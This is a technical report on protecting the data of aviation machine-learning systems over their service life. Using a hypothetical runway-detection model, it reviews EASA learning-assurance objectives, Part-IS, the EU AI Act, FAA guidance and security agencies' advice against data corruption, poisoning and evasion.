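# Protecting the Data of Aviation AI Systems from Error and Attack Throughout Their Service Life

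## How data shapes an aviation AI system and where it can be corrupted

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples. The programmer of a conventional autopilot writes out every rule, whereas a machine learning developer collects many examples with the right answers attached, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its answers come close to those. Aviation developers are working on such models for landing guidance, traffic detection, maintenance inspection and air traffic control. Because the examples replace some of the rules a programmer would write, damage to them can make an aircraft system unsafe even when every line of its code is correct. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly wrote in a conference paper, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, that nobody can separate a model's behaviour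 from the data and learning process behind it.

Data corruption here means any unintended or unauthorised change, loss or falsification of data. It can happen anywhere in the data pipeline, the steps that carry data from its source through labelling, storage and training to the aircraft, and from the aircraft back to the developer.

To illustrate the steps, this section uses a hypothetical system that detects the runway in camera images during an airliner's approach. Its developer trained and tested the model on 1,000,000 labelled images of 3 MB each, or 3 terabytes in all. The system flies on 300 aircraft, each making four approaches a day, for 20 years. This gives 438,000 approaches a year and about 8.8 million over the system's life, so a fault that occurs once in a million approaches would occur about nine times.

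Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual landing among the agency's concrete use cases. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a system for this with three stages. The first finds the runway and crops the image around it, the second locates features such as the runway's four corners, and the third computes the aircraft's position from those corners. An error in the crop therefore carries through to the position.

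### From labelled images to a model on the aircraft

A model of this kind is a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. During training the algorithm runs an image through the formula, compares the predicted corners with the corners in the label, and shifts the weights a little so that the error shrinks. It does this over and over. In symbols, it looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

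$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the model's answer, and $\ell$ a measure of how far the answer lies from the label. The real runway appears nowhere in the formula. The label stands in for it, and the algorithm fits a wrong label exactly as it fits a right one.

For example, if $\ell$ is the squared error, the best single answer for a group of near-identical images is the average of their labels. If 5% of those labels put a corner 40 pixels too far left, the best answer moves 2 pixels left for every image in the group, including the correctly labelled ones. If all the bad labels instead belong to images with a distinctive mark, the model can reproduce the full 40-pixel error whenever the mark appears and perform normally the rest of the time. Behaviour planted in this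 way is called a backdoor, and deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning.

Developers divide their examples into three separate sets. They fit the model on the training set, choose between candidate versions with the validation set, and measure the final version's performance on the test set. Then they freeze the model, so its weights no longer change. To adapt it to the aircraft's computer, engineers remove the parts needed only for training, change the file format, and often switch to simpler arithmetic. The result is the inference model, which computes answers from camera images in flight.

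Code review can miss a fault that came from the training data. In conventional avionics, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement and back. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that no such link exists between a requirement and a learned parameter. They also doubt that anyone could write the requirement in full, because no text can define how a runway looks in every light and weather. The developer instead uses millions of images, "betting" that these will complete the specification. A reviewer can read all of the training program and flight software and find both correct, even if the training data was corrupted. A model trained on corrupted data runs the same code as one trained on clean data and differs only in its parameter values, which a person cannot interpret.

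*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) trains a runway model on the LARDv2 image dataset and breaks the model's internal signals into parts that a person can interpret, to check that its predictions are based mostly on the content of the scene rather than its style. The paper describes producing such evidence as an open technical problem, so for now the assurance of a model depends heavily on the assurance of its data.

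### One image through the pipeline

The table uses the example of a single frame from a data-collection flight, showing a runway in thin haze. It traces the frame to the aircraft and back, listing one accident and one attack, out of many possible, at each step.

| Step | What happens | An accident | An attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera takes the frame; a recorder adds time and position | The recorder's clock runs a second late, which puts the position about 70 m out at 140 knots | A data supplier's employee slips in doctored frames |
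| Label | An annotator marks the runway's four corners | The annotator marks a parallel taxiway | A bribed annotator shifts the corners on chosen images |
| Archive | The developer stores image and label with the rest of the 3 TB | A move to new disks cuts off the end of some files | An intruder swaps the label and edits the catalogue to match |
| Training set | Software resizes the frame and assigns it to one of the three sets | The script rescales the image and leaves the corner coordinates as they were | An insider edits the file lists so that hard cases drop out of the test set |
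| Model | Training turns the frame into tiny changes in the weights | A loading bug pairs each image with the next image's label | A tampered software library alters labels in memory, while the stored files stay clean |
| Aircraft | Engineers convert the frozen model and load it on the fleet | Simpler arithmetic changes some answers | Someone replaces the model file before loading |
| Service | The fleet's cameras supply new images | A knock tilts the camera in its mount | Someone projects an image onto the runway |
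| Retraining | Recordings from the fleet return to the developer as new examples | A download fault loses the frames from the most difficult approaches | An attacker plants recordings for the next version to learn from |

The aircraft receives only the trained weights, not the frame, whose contribution to those weights is mixed with the contributions of all the other training images. An engineer who later learns that the label was wrong cannot take that one image out of the model. The usual remedy is to correct the label and train again, which is possible only if the archive still holds the original frame and a record of what was done to it.

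The operational data in the last row, meaning the inputs, databases and recordings that a deployed system uses or produces, can become training data. A camera that has been slightly crooked for months first causes harm on one aircraft. If nobody notices, its recordings can then be used to train the next model for all 300 aircraft.

### Three routes to harm

Corrupted training data changes the model, and every aircraft that loads that model has the same fault until the developer issues a new version. Vidot and colleagues list mislabelled data as one possible cause of unintended behaviour that the usual development activities can neither measure nor prevent.

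Corrupted test data hides a model's faults without changing the model or its training data. Suppose the test set holds 100,000 images, 500 of them taken in low winter sun, and the model misses the runway in 200 of those 500 and in 50 of the rest. The true miss rate is 0.25%. If the low-sun images are lost from the test set, the measured rate falls to 0.05%, a fifth of the true rate.

This kind of fault can occur without an attacker. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a runway-detection case study in which images of the same runway were so alike that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set. The study therefore put all images of each runway in one set or the other. A random split can cause the same problem in the test set. If the invented developer's million images show 1,000 runways, with 1,000 images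 each, a random one-in-ten split puts about 100 images of every runway into the test set. The model is then tested only on runways it saw in training, though it will encounter unfamiliar ones in service.

Corrupted operational data causes errors even in a model whose weights are correct and whose test results were valid. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, gives the example of an attacker who projects images onto a runway, making a landing aid warn the pilot of an object there. Security specialists call this evasion. The tilted camera has a similar effect without anyone intending it. The extent of the harm depends on the source. One bad camera affects four approaches a day, while an error in a runway database that the whole fleet shares could affect 1,200.

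Corrupted training data and corrupted in-flight inputs need different defences. Securing the training archive does not stop an attacker with a projector beside the runway from altering what the aircraft's camera captures. Even a perfect check of in-flight images does not protect against a poisoned model, which can misread a clean image.

### An unchanged file can still be wrong

Much of data protection consists of showing that nobody has altered a file. This property is integrity, which EASA defines as the degree of assurance that data have not been lost or altered since collection. Accuracy is how close a recorded value is to the true one. The annotator's taxiway label was inaccurate, but it will have perfect integrity if the archive keeps it unchanged for 20 years.

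A wrong value can be hard to detect when it falls within the expected range, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit that passes for Celsius. EASA calls such a value an inlier. A range check won't catch it, and neither will a comparison with the stored original, because the original contains the same mistake. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by inserting a doctored image before the developer starts keeping records. The image will pass every later integrity check, because those checks only confirm that it hasn't changed since it was recorded.

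Representativeness is a property of the whole dataset. A million accurate, unaltered images make a poor training set for winter operations if nearly all of them were taken on clear summer days. Vidot and colleagues therefore treat representativeness as a separate requirement, since having data free of errors and wrong labels is necessary but not sufficient.

The developer has to define the conditions that the data should represent. This definition is the operational design domain, or ODD: the range of conditions in which the machine-learning component is designed to work. For the runway detector, it would cover distance and angle to the runway, weather and time of day, as well as factors that matter only to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA uses a broader term, "operational domain", for the conditions in which the whole system operates. Werner, Christensen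 and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses "ODD" for this system-level description.

The developer uses the ODD to guide which images to collect, and the aircraft can later check whether its inputs fall within the ODD. A mistake in the ODD therefore affects both the training data and these checks. If the developer leaves snow-covered runways out of an ODD that should include them, the training set can match the ODD perfectly and still lack images of those runways.

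### Frozen models and learning in service

A system could in principle keep adjusting its weights in flight, which is called online learning, but every approach would then be a chance to corrupt the model. Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen at the time of approval. EASA expects the applicant to confirm that the system has no capability for online learning, and states that applications involving online learning "will not be accepted by EASA at this stage".

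The agency published a Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) named reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as the new material. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, does not require learning in service, because a developer can do all of it in a simulator and freeze the result. EASA mentioned no change to the exclusion of learning in service in the announcement or in its September conference paper, where Issue 03 was still a proposal. Developers should plan on the exclusion remaining unless a final text says otherwise.

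When a model's weights are frozen in service, training data can corrupt it only when the developer builds or updates it. Someone who feeds false scenes to the fleet's cameras may mislead the system on individual approaches, but the 438,000 approaches flown in a year don't change the weights until the developer chooses to retrain on recordings of them. The developer has time to inspect those recordings first.

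Freezing the model provides real but limited protection. A model that was poisoned before it was frozen stays poisoned, and an attacker can still swap the model file or mislead the system through its camera. Airports, cameras and weather also change over 20 years, which engineers call drift, so the developer will probably have to retrain the model at some point, and poisoned data could then enter again.

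### The W-shaped process and assurance levels

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They break the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones down the left side until they reach individual pieces of hardware and software, then test each piece and the assembled system up the right side. According to Werner and colleagues, machine learning causes problems for this process because it makes data, rather than requirements, drive development. EASA's response is learning assurance, the planned activities and evidence that give confidence in a trained model, and it arranges them in a W.

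The first V of the W runs down through requirements, data collection and labelling to training, then up to checking the trained model on the test set. The second runs down through converting the model for the aircraft's computer, then up through checking the converted model, followed by integrating it with the camera and the rest of the system. Conventional parts go through the ordinary V at the same time.

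Developers use the test set on both upward strokes of the W, so a corrupted one can let the same bad model pass twice. EASA also cautions that when a model fails its test and the developers repair the data or the training settings, the repair may invalidate the test set, and they may need a new, independent one.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier work that found the W insufficient for safe development and favoured a process closer to DevOps, in which building and operating a system form one continuous cycle. The criticism has some force for data protection, because the data pipeline is a loop, while the W has an endpoint. EASA does ask for recording and monitoring after entry into service, so the disagreement is partly about how to draw the process. The basic scheme seems likely to survive, since mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of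 the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the W, the ODD and assurance levels as still in place.

An assurance level sets how rigorously a component must be developed, based on how severe its failure could be. For airborne equipment, the relevant levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor). In Issue 02, EASA says it will not initially accept machine-learning components with items at level A or B, and it also rules out lowering the level of items inside a machine-learning component. This suggests an advisory role for the runway detector, with a pilot who can compare its output with other guidance.

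EASA expects data requirements to become stricter as a function's criticality rises. For a low-criticality function, it might accept a test set that shares some images with the training and validation sets, but a more critical function would need a strictly independent test set.

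## What regulators and security agencies ask for

EASA's detailed expectations for data are still guidance, but the EU rules known as Part-IS already bind European developers. They require aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. Part-IS has applied to approved design and production organisations since 16 October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance organisations and most others since 22 February 2026. The EU AI Act is also law, but its articles on data apply to aircraft only through aviation rules that EASA has not yet finished.

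The fullest guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. It contains numbered objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval), with suggested ways to meet many of them. EASA describes these as a first framework, not as definitive means of compliance.

EASA has since published two drafts. One is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment issued on 10 November 2025 with specifications for trustworthy AI. The other is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA still listed as "Proposed" on 5 December 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported plans for a second NPA in 2026 to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent AI work does not include that second notice.

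Developers therefore still have to base their plans on Issue 02. Little of that work should be wasted, because *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 as the basis for the new rules.

### Objectives for building the datasets

The work starts with objective DA-04, under which the applicant writes data quality requirements (DQRs) for all data that will train, test or verify the model. A DQR is a stated, checkable property that the data must have. EASA's minimum list covers relevance, origin, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, protection from corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the three datasets. EASA suggests starting from ED-76A, an existing standard for aeronautical databases, and adding requirements for machine learning.

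DA-04 covers corruption while data are "stored, processed, or transmitted", but in a note EASA refers readers to its provisions for organisations when the alteration is deliberate. Suppose the developer of the runway detector meets the DQR with checksums, short values computed from a file to reveal accidental changes. These would reveal damage from failing disks and broken downloads, but not a label changed by an intruder who also recomputes the checksum, so the developer needs to meet the security objectives as well.

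EASA allows a developer to treat a later stage, such as delivery, as the origin of data that comes from outside. If the developer buys 200,000 of its images from a survey company and treats delivery as their origin, it must explain how the company managed them until then.

The eight DM objectives follow the data from collection to a final check.

| Objective | What the applicant does | For the runway detector |
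|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identifies sources and collects data that fit the ODD and the DQRs | Flies to snow-covered runways if the ODD includes them |
| DM-02 | Checks that labels meet the DQRs | Sets a maximum corner error in pixels and measures the labelling company's work against it |
| DM-03 | Defines the operations that prepare the data | Lists cropping, resizing and brightness correction in order |
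| DM-04 | Documents the cleaning and formatting | Records how the software converts units and treats damaged frames |
| DM-05 | Documents any hand-designed input features | Usually nothing, because image models learn their own features |
| DM-06 | Divides the data into training, validation and test sets | Keeps all images of one runway in the same set |
| DM-07 | Verifies the data throughout the process | Rechecks corner positions after each resizing |
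| DM-08 | Confirms at the end that the ODD and datasets were appropriate | Looks for gaps in the test set once the model works on the aircraft's computer |

Under DM-04, EASA also expects a mechanism that ensures the data still meet the DQRs after every transformation. Such a mechanism should catch the faulty rescaling script described earlier.

DM-07 probably takes the most work. To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each. The runway detector has 10,000 cells if its ODD is divided into ten bands of distance, ten of horizontal angle, five of vertical angle, four of light and five of weather, with an average of 100 images per cell. Adding ten types of runway surface and marking cuts the average to ten, and many cells will probably be empty. EASA accepts, drawing on an EU research project on approving machine learning called MLEAP,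 that such assessments are made case by case and usually need extensive expert judgement.

Some of the errors EASA lists under DM-07 arise during the developer's own work. The camera used in development may differ from the one in service, or someone cleaning the data may mistake a valid hard case for an outlier and remove it. EASA also wants the applicant to trace each dataset back to its source through every intermediate version and to show that each operation is reproducible.

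Issue 02 is not entirely consistent on the independence of datasets. A note to DA-04 may allow shared images in low-criticality uses, but under DM-07 EASA says that the test set of any safety-related application should share no data point with the other sets. A developer would be wise to follow the stricter wording, since a runway detector is safety-related at any assurance level.

The developer can complete DM-08 only after verifying the converted model on its target computer, so the datasets have to survive intact at least until then. Objective CM-01 extends this duty much further. It requires the applicant to put the collected data, the three datasets behind the frozen model and all the tools that transformed them under configuration management. Each item then has an identity, a version and an approved baseline that can change only through a controlled process. The applicant also has to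 set a retention period, but EASA does not specify how many years it should last. The detector's developer would need to keep the original resizing software as well as the 3 terabytes of images to be able to reproduce the training set.

### Objectives for security and service

Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety. Besides poisoning and evasion, EASA describes "oracle" attacks, in which an attacker sends a model many carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs. An attacker with a stolen runway detector could test thousands of altered pictures, find the small change that most shifts the runway corners it detects, and then reproduce that change beside a real runway.

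EASA asks the applicant to document how it will reduce these risks (IS-02) and to verify that the measures work (IS-03). As an example of verification, it mentions STRIP, a technique for testing a model against poisoning before it enters service. EASA knows of no protective measure that has proved effective in all cases, and it warns that the protection of a machine-learning system may degrade faster than that of ordinary avionics. It therefore wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

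Provision ORG-02 extends security from the product to the organisation, which should continuously assess risks in design, production and operation. EASA's scenarios cover tampering with the training, validation and test sets. They also cover denial of service, which an attacker could cause with a "sponge example", an input built to make the model compute for an unusually long time. On approach, a one-second delay would leave the computed position about 70 m out of date.

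To prepare for the years in service, EASA asks the applicant to decide which data to record (objective SA-02) and to define the measures, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold (SA-03). Suppose the runway detector's developer assumed that 2% of approaches would be to snowy runways, or 8,760 out of 438,000 a year. Before entry into service, the developer should decide how large a difference between the real count and this figure would require an investigation. If a download fault loses recordings from snowy airports, the count will be wrong, which is one reason EASA also asks the applicant to protect the integrity of the data it collects.

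For aircraft, EASA suggests managing these checks through the process that produces compulsory maintenance tasks at certification. It left guidance for other fields, such as air traffic control, for later. Under ORG-03, the organisation then uses the recordings to assess safety continuously, looking for trends that reduce safety margins and resolving the problems it finds.

### The ceiling on assurance levels

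EASA initially excludes items at levels A and B, so its guidance covers only functions whose failure would be less than hazardous. For air traffic systems, it excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2 and assurance levels 1 to 3. For unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, EASA accepts only level D or its equivalents. It says it set the general limit because there is a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet some of the harder objectives at high criticality, and that it will revisit the limit.

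The runway detector learns from labelled images, so it is still eligible for levels C and D. AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet, described a similar product from the company Daedalean as a "Level 1A" system. Level 1A belongs to a separate scale that rates how much the AI does relative to the person, and it means that the AI only assists. A system that only assists can still be too critical. If a pilot in fog would probably follow a false runway position to the ground, the failure could be catastrophic even though the pilot made the final decision.

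Avionics engineers can sometimes get around such limits by building a highly critical function from two independent items, each developed at a lower level. EASA does not accept this within a machine-learning component, so two level C runway models inside one component could not together support a level B function.

EASA accepts independent monitoring, with a conventional backup system ready to take over, to make up for incomplete evidence about how a model learned or how well people can explain it. However good the backup is, the applicant must still complete the full safety and security assessments, including IS-01 to IS-03.

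### What the drafts change for data

Judging by EASA's description, NPA 2025-07 mainly turns existing expectations into proposed rules. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency at length, lists representative data, traceability, independence between datasets, quality controls and continuing verification, all of which are already in Issue 02. EASA would also keep a limit on criticality and continue to bar learning in service. Developers would retrain offline and introduce the new model through a controlled, documented change.

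Access to operational data could be more contentious. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that manufacturers should use pilot-generated data only with pilots' collective consent, and never for commercial or punitive purposes. A recording of an approach shows how the crew flew it as well as what the runway looked like. If crews withhold consent, the developer may lose the recordings it needs for SA-02 and for retraining. In Issue 02, EASA promised that Issue 03 would include guidelines on the ownership and use of such data.

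Proposed Issue 03 covers advanced automation, which EASA calls "Level 3", where the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which changes what a developer has to protect, because a model trained in a simulator gets its examples from there. A wrong crosswind formula in the simulator could do the same damage as a batch of wrong labels.

### Part-IS and the AI Act

EASA's guidance for design and production organisations, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), sets out the main tasks under Part-IS. An organisation has to establish an information security management system, which is a standing set of policies, roles and procedures. It has to identify everything that could be exposed to security risks, including its links to other organisations, then assess and treat those risks. It also has to detect security events, report them to the authorities and check its own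 compliance. Part-IS does not specifically address training sets.

These duties cover an image archive whenever tampering with it could affect safety. In Issue 02, EASA names data poisoning during development as an example of what Part-IS will require organisations to manage. Protection against poisoning therefore has the clearest legal basis of any part of data protection today, ahead of preventing wrong labels or missing winter images.

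An organisation that believes it poses no security risk to aviation safety can ask for an exemption. Its application has to include an overview of its systems, a risk assessment and its accountable manager's signature, among other things. The developer of a landing aid would struggle to show that it poses no such risk.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Waller quotes the article's passage on bias, which calls for particular attention where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The runway detector would have this problem if the aircraft recorded only the approaches on which the model found a runway, because the next training set would then leave out the runways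 it missed. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists data poisoning and misleading inputs among the attacks that providers must address.

Neither article applies directly to an airliner's equipment. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules on AI for airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response and hopes the same framework can later serve other parts of aviation.

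The AI Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products. Developers should not rely on that date, because the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would amend both the Act and the basic aviation regulation to simplify how the Act takes effect. For an aircraft system, the pace of EASA's own rulemaking matters more than the Act's general dates. According to Waller, the current phase of that rulemaking runs to 2027.

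### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published less about datasets than EASA. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but does not list data objectives as EASA does. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. A runway detector that is frozen after training would count as learned AI. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

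The FAA has long set security requirements through special conditions attached to individual aircraft designs. In August 2024 it proposed to replace them with standing rules for transport aircraft, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify and reduce the risks from unauthorised electronic interaction with the aircraft's equipment and networks. The proposal has no equivalent of the Part-IS duty to run an organisation-wide security management system. The proposed rules would probably apply to a training archive on the ground only to the extent that tampering there could affect the aircraft's equipment.

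A joint standard could bring the two sides closer. WG-114/G-34, a joint working group of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is responsible for ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for developing and approving aviation products that use machine learning. Publication was due in June 2026, and the group also planned a separate report on security. Werner and colleagues explain that the industry needs something new because existing standards, such as DO-178 for software and DO-200B for databases, are insufficient for AI-based systems. In Issue 02, EASA expected to refine its advice on data requirements as the group's work progressed. Before citing ED-324 in a certification plan, an applicant should confirm which issue is current and whether its authority accepts it.

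### Security agencies' advice on AI data

The most specific American advice comes from outside aviation. The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten practices, in shortened form, are:

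1. Use reliable sources, and track provenance in a signed record that people can add to but not rewrite.
2. Check integrity during storage and transport with checksums and cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints of files.
3. Sign the original data and every revision digitally, with methods that resist quantum computers.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure that isolates sensitive operations.
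5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on devices that meet FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep repeating the security risk assessment.

The agencies then examine three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Their supply-chain examples include public image datasets that are lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. According to the NSA, an attacker could gain enough control of some datasets to corrupt them for as little as $60, and of many others for about $1,000. A developer that takes all its own runway photographs avoids this problem, unless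 it starts from a general vision model that someone else trained on such a dataset.

The agencies' category of maliciously modified data includes several faults that can occur without an attacker, such as missing descriptions, statistical bias and accidental duplicates. Near-duplicates matter for the runway detector because its data include 1,000 similar images of each runway.

The agencies' rule of thumb is that gradual change in a system's performance suggests drift, while abrupt change suggests an attack. This seems useful for deciding where to look first, but it can mislead in aviation. A knock that tilts a camera causes abrupt change too, and an attacker could cause gradual change by adding bad recordings a few at a time.

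### How the American and European approaches fit together

The advice from EASA and the American agencies is complementary. EASA says what a developer has to demonstrate about its data and mostly leaves the choice of technology open. The American agencies name algorithms and storage standards but have no safety assessment to connect them to. A developer could sign and encrypt every file and still fail EASA's DM-07 because all its pictures were taken in summer. Checks on completeness, in turn, would not reveal that a former employee still had the password to the archive. EASA maps the tasks in Part-IS to the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which provides a practical link between the two sets of advice.

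Some general security advice needs adapting for certified aircraft. NSA recommends using algorithms to find and remove statistically unusual data before training. These could remove the detector's pictures taken in low winter sun, and EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers as a source of error. The agencies also advise updating models regularly with current data, but a certified model can change only through an approved process. Their advice to discard files that fail a hash check makes sense for downloads, but an aviation developer may need to keep a failed file as evidence.

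For the runway detector, the European documents and ordinary contracts would divide the work roughly as follows. "Manufacturer" means the company that develops the detector and applies for its approval.

| Task | Manufacturer | Data or labelling supplier | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Writes the DQRs and checks each delivery | Meets the DQRs in its contract | Maintains the cameras |
| Origin | Traces every dataset to its source | Documents how it collected or labelled the images | Records which aircraft and camera produced each recording |
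| Security | Runs a Part-IS system that covers the archive and training | Follows the security terms in its contract | Runs its own Part-IS system, covering model loading and recordings |
| Service data | Decides what to record and sets the thresholds | Usually no role | Collects the recordings and returns them intact |
| Faults | Gives others a way to report weaknesses | Reports errors it finds after delivery | Reports misleading outputs and security events |
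| Archive | Keeps the data, tools and versions | Keeps its source records for the contract period | Keeps a record of which model flew on which aircraft |

EASA addresses nearly all its data objectives to the applicant, so a supplier's duties depend heavily on its contract. A labelling company with no aviation approval has no direct duties under Part-IS, even though one of its annotators could shift the labelled corners on chosen images. The manufacturer has to include that company among the outside organisations in its own risk assessment and write the necessary checks, records and access limits into the contract before sending it any images.

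## Setting data requirements and assessing threats

A safety assessment starts with what could go wrong in flight and how serious it would be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative assessment for vision-based landing. They class an undetected runway as major (level C), allowed once in 10,000 approaches, and an error in the aircraft's latitude as hazardous (level B), allowed once in 10 million. Over the runway detector's 8.8 million approaches, these limits permit about 880 undetected runways and about one latitude error.

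A labelling company can't work out from either figure how carefully to mark a corner, so the developer has to turn both figures into checkable properties of images and labels. The aviation industry already does a simpler version of this for navigation databases.

### The standard for aeronautical data

The European standard ED-76A, equivalent to the American DO-200B, covers the processing of runway coordinates, terrain, obstacles and similar data between their origin and their use. According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine et al., 2020), it sets requirements for data quality, for the processing itself (procedures, tools, staff competence and cybersecurity) and for the quality management that checks both.

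The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), a circular on complying with DO-200B, lists seven characteristics of data quality. Most have a counterpart for training images.

| Characteristic | For a runway coordinate | For the detector's images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The stored position lies within a set distance of the true one | Each labelled corner lies within a set number of pixels of the real one |
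| Resolution | The value has enough decimal places | The runway is enough pixels wide at the greatest distance |
| Assurance level | The user can be confident that nothing has corrupted the value | The same applies to each file, but the harm depends on the pattern of errors |
| Traceability | A record leads back to the surveyor | A record leads back to the flight, camera and annotator |
| Timeliness | The value is valid on the day of the flight | The camera and runway markings match those now in service |
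| Completeness | Every runway on a list is present | No list of all possible images exists, so the developer needs a statistical rule |
| Format | The avionics can read it | The training software reads units and pixel coordinates correctly |

Aeronautical data is sorted into three integrity classes, routine, essential and critical, by how much harm a corrupted value could do. The FAA treats routine data as having no safety effect and doesn't require acceptance of a database that contains only routine data. Engineers often attach a chance of corruption to each class: 1 in 1,000 for routine data, 1 in 100,000 for essential and 1 in 100 million for critical. Those numbers come from older editions of Annex 15, the international standard on aeronautical information, so a developer should check the current edition before putting them in a certification plan.

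The data process assurance level (DPAL) is the more useful measure in day-to-day work. It sets how much checking the data receive during processing, with Level 1 the strictest. The company derives the DPAL from the safety assessment of the system that uses the data. The FAA also expects more rigorous security controls at stricter DPALs. If a company processes data of different levels together, the FAA recommends treating all of it at the strictest level involved. Otherwise, the company has to keep data of different levels separate.

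EUROCAE issued a newer edition, ED-76B, *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data*, in June 2024 and a corrected version that December. The consultancy AFuzion already refers to a DO-200C, but the FAA still lists its DO-200B circular as active, so a new project should agree on an edition with its authority early.

### One bad coordinate and one bad image

If the runway database places the start of a runway 200 m from its true position, every approach that uses the entry will have the same error. One bad label among the detector's 1,000 images of that runway has a much smaller effect. If the label puts a corner 40 pixels off, the average label moves by 0.04 pixels.

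A limit on the share of bad items therefore works for coordinates but not for images. For example, 1,000 bad labels in the million would exactly match the old figure for routine data. The model would barely change if these labels were spread evenly, one to each runway, but if they were all on a single runway, they could teach it a 40-pixel error there. About 438 approaches a year would encounter that error if the fleet's traffic is spread evenly over the 1,000 runways.

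The test set needs stronger protection than the training set, although it is much smaller, because losing a few test images can change whether a model passes. If each of 100,000 test images is treated as one approach, for simplicity, the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows ten misses. A model that misses 15 fails, but it would pass if six of those 15 images disappeared from the test set.

Picard and colleagues find the general approach of ED-76A relevant to machine learning but identify underlying differences. With a navigation database, the software still defines everything the system can do, and engineers can verify some properties from the code without looking at the data. They can also calculate how precise an airport map must be from the required precision of the flight path, but they have no equivalent calculation for a learned model.

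Approval also differs between databases and trained models. The FAA can accept a supplier's process with a formal letter, after which some suppliers can update the data on aircraft without a new design approval each time. That makes sense when an update adds a runway without changing the software. Retraining on new images changes the model's behaviour in ways that an audit of the process can't predict, so a retrained model still needs its own approval. The circular also excludes configuration files and parameter data, so it probably wouldn't cover the detector's weights, though it would cover a runway database on the same aircraft.

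Some of its requirements are still worth adopting. Suppliers must report confirmed errors within 72 hours if the errors could affect safety, and they must audit themselves at least once a year. The developer could write both terms into its labelling contract.

### From approach geometry to pixels

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how to derive image requirements from flying conditions. They start with a "generic landing approach cone", which covers distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, descent angles from 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and positions up to 4 degrees to either side. It also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. They then project this geometry through the camera to find where the runway can appear in the image. They also translate weather conditions into image properties, so a requirement to work in mist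 becomes a range of contrast and brightness.

The translation can expose problems in the original conditions. Cappi and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, and they measure distance to an aiming point 300 m past the runway's start. At 0.08 nautical miles (148 m) from that point, the aircraft has already crossed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't see all of it. The visibility condition therefore removes the last part of the cone. Cappi and colleagues expect such restrictions to go back to the system's designers for negotiation.

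The same geometry gives a tolerance for labels. A runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears about $w = fW/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If a system estimated distance from this width alone, an error of $\delta$ pixels would shift the estimate by roughly

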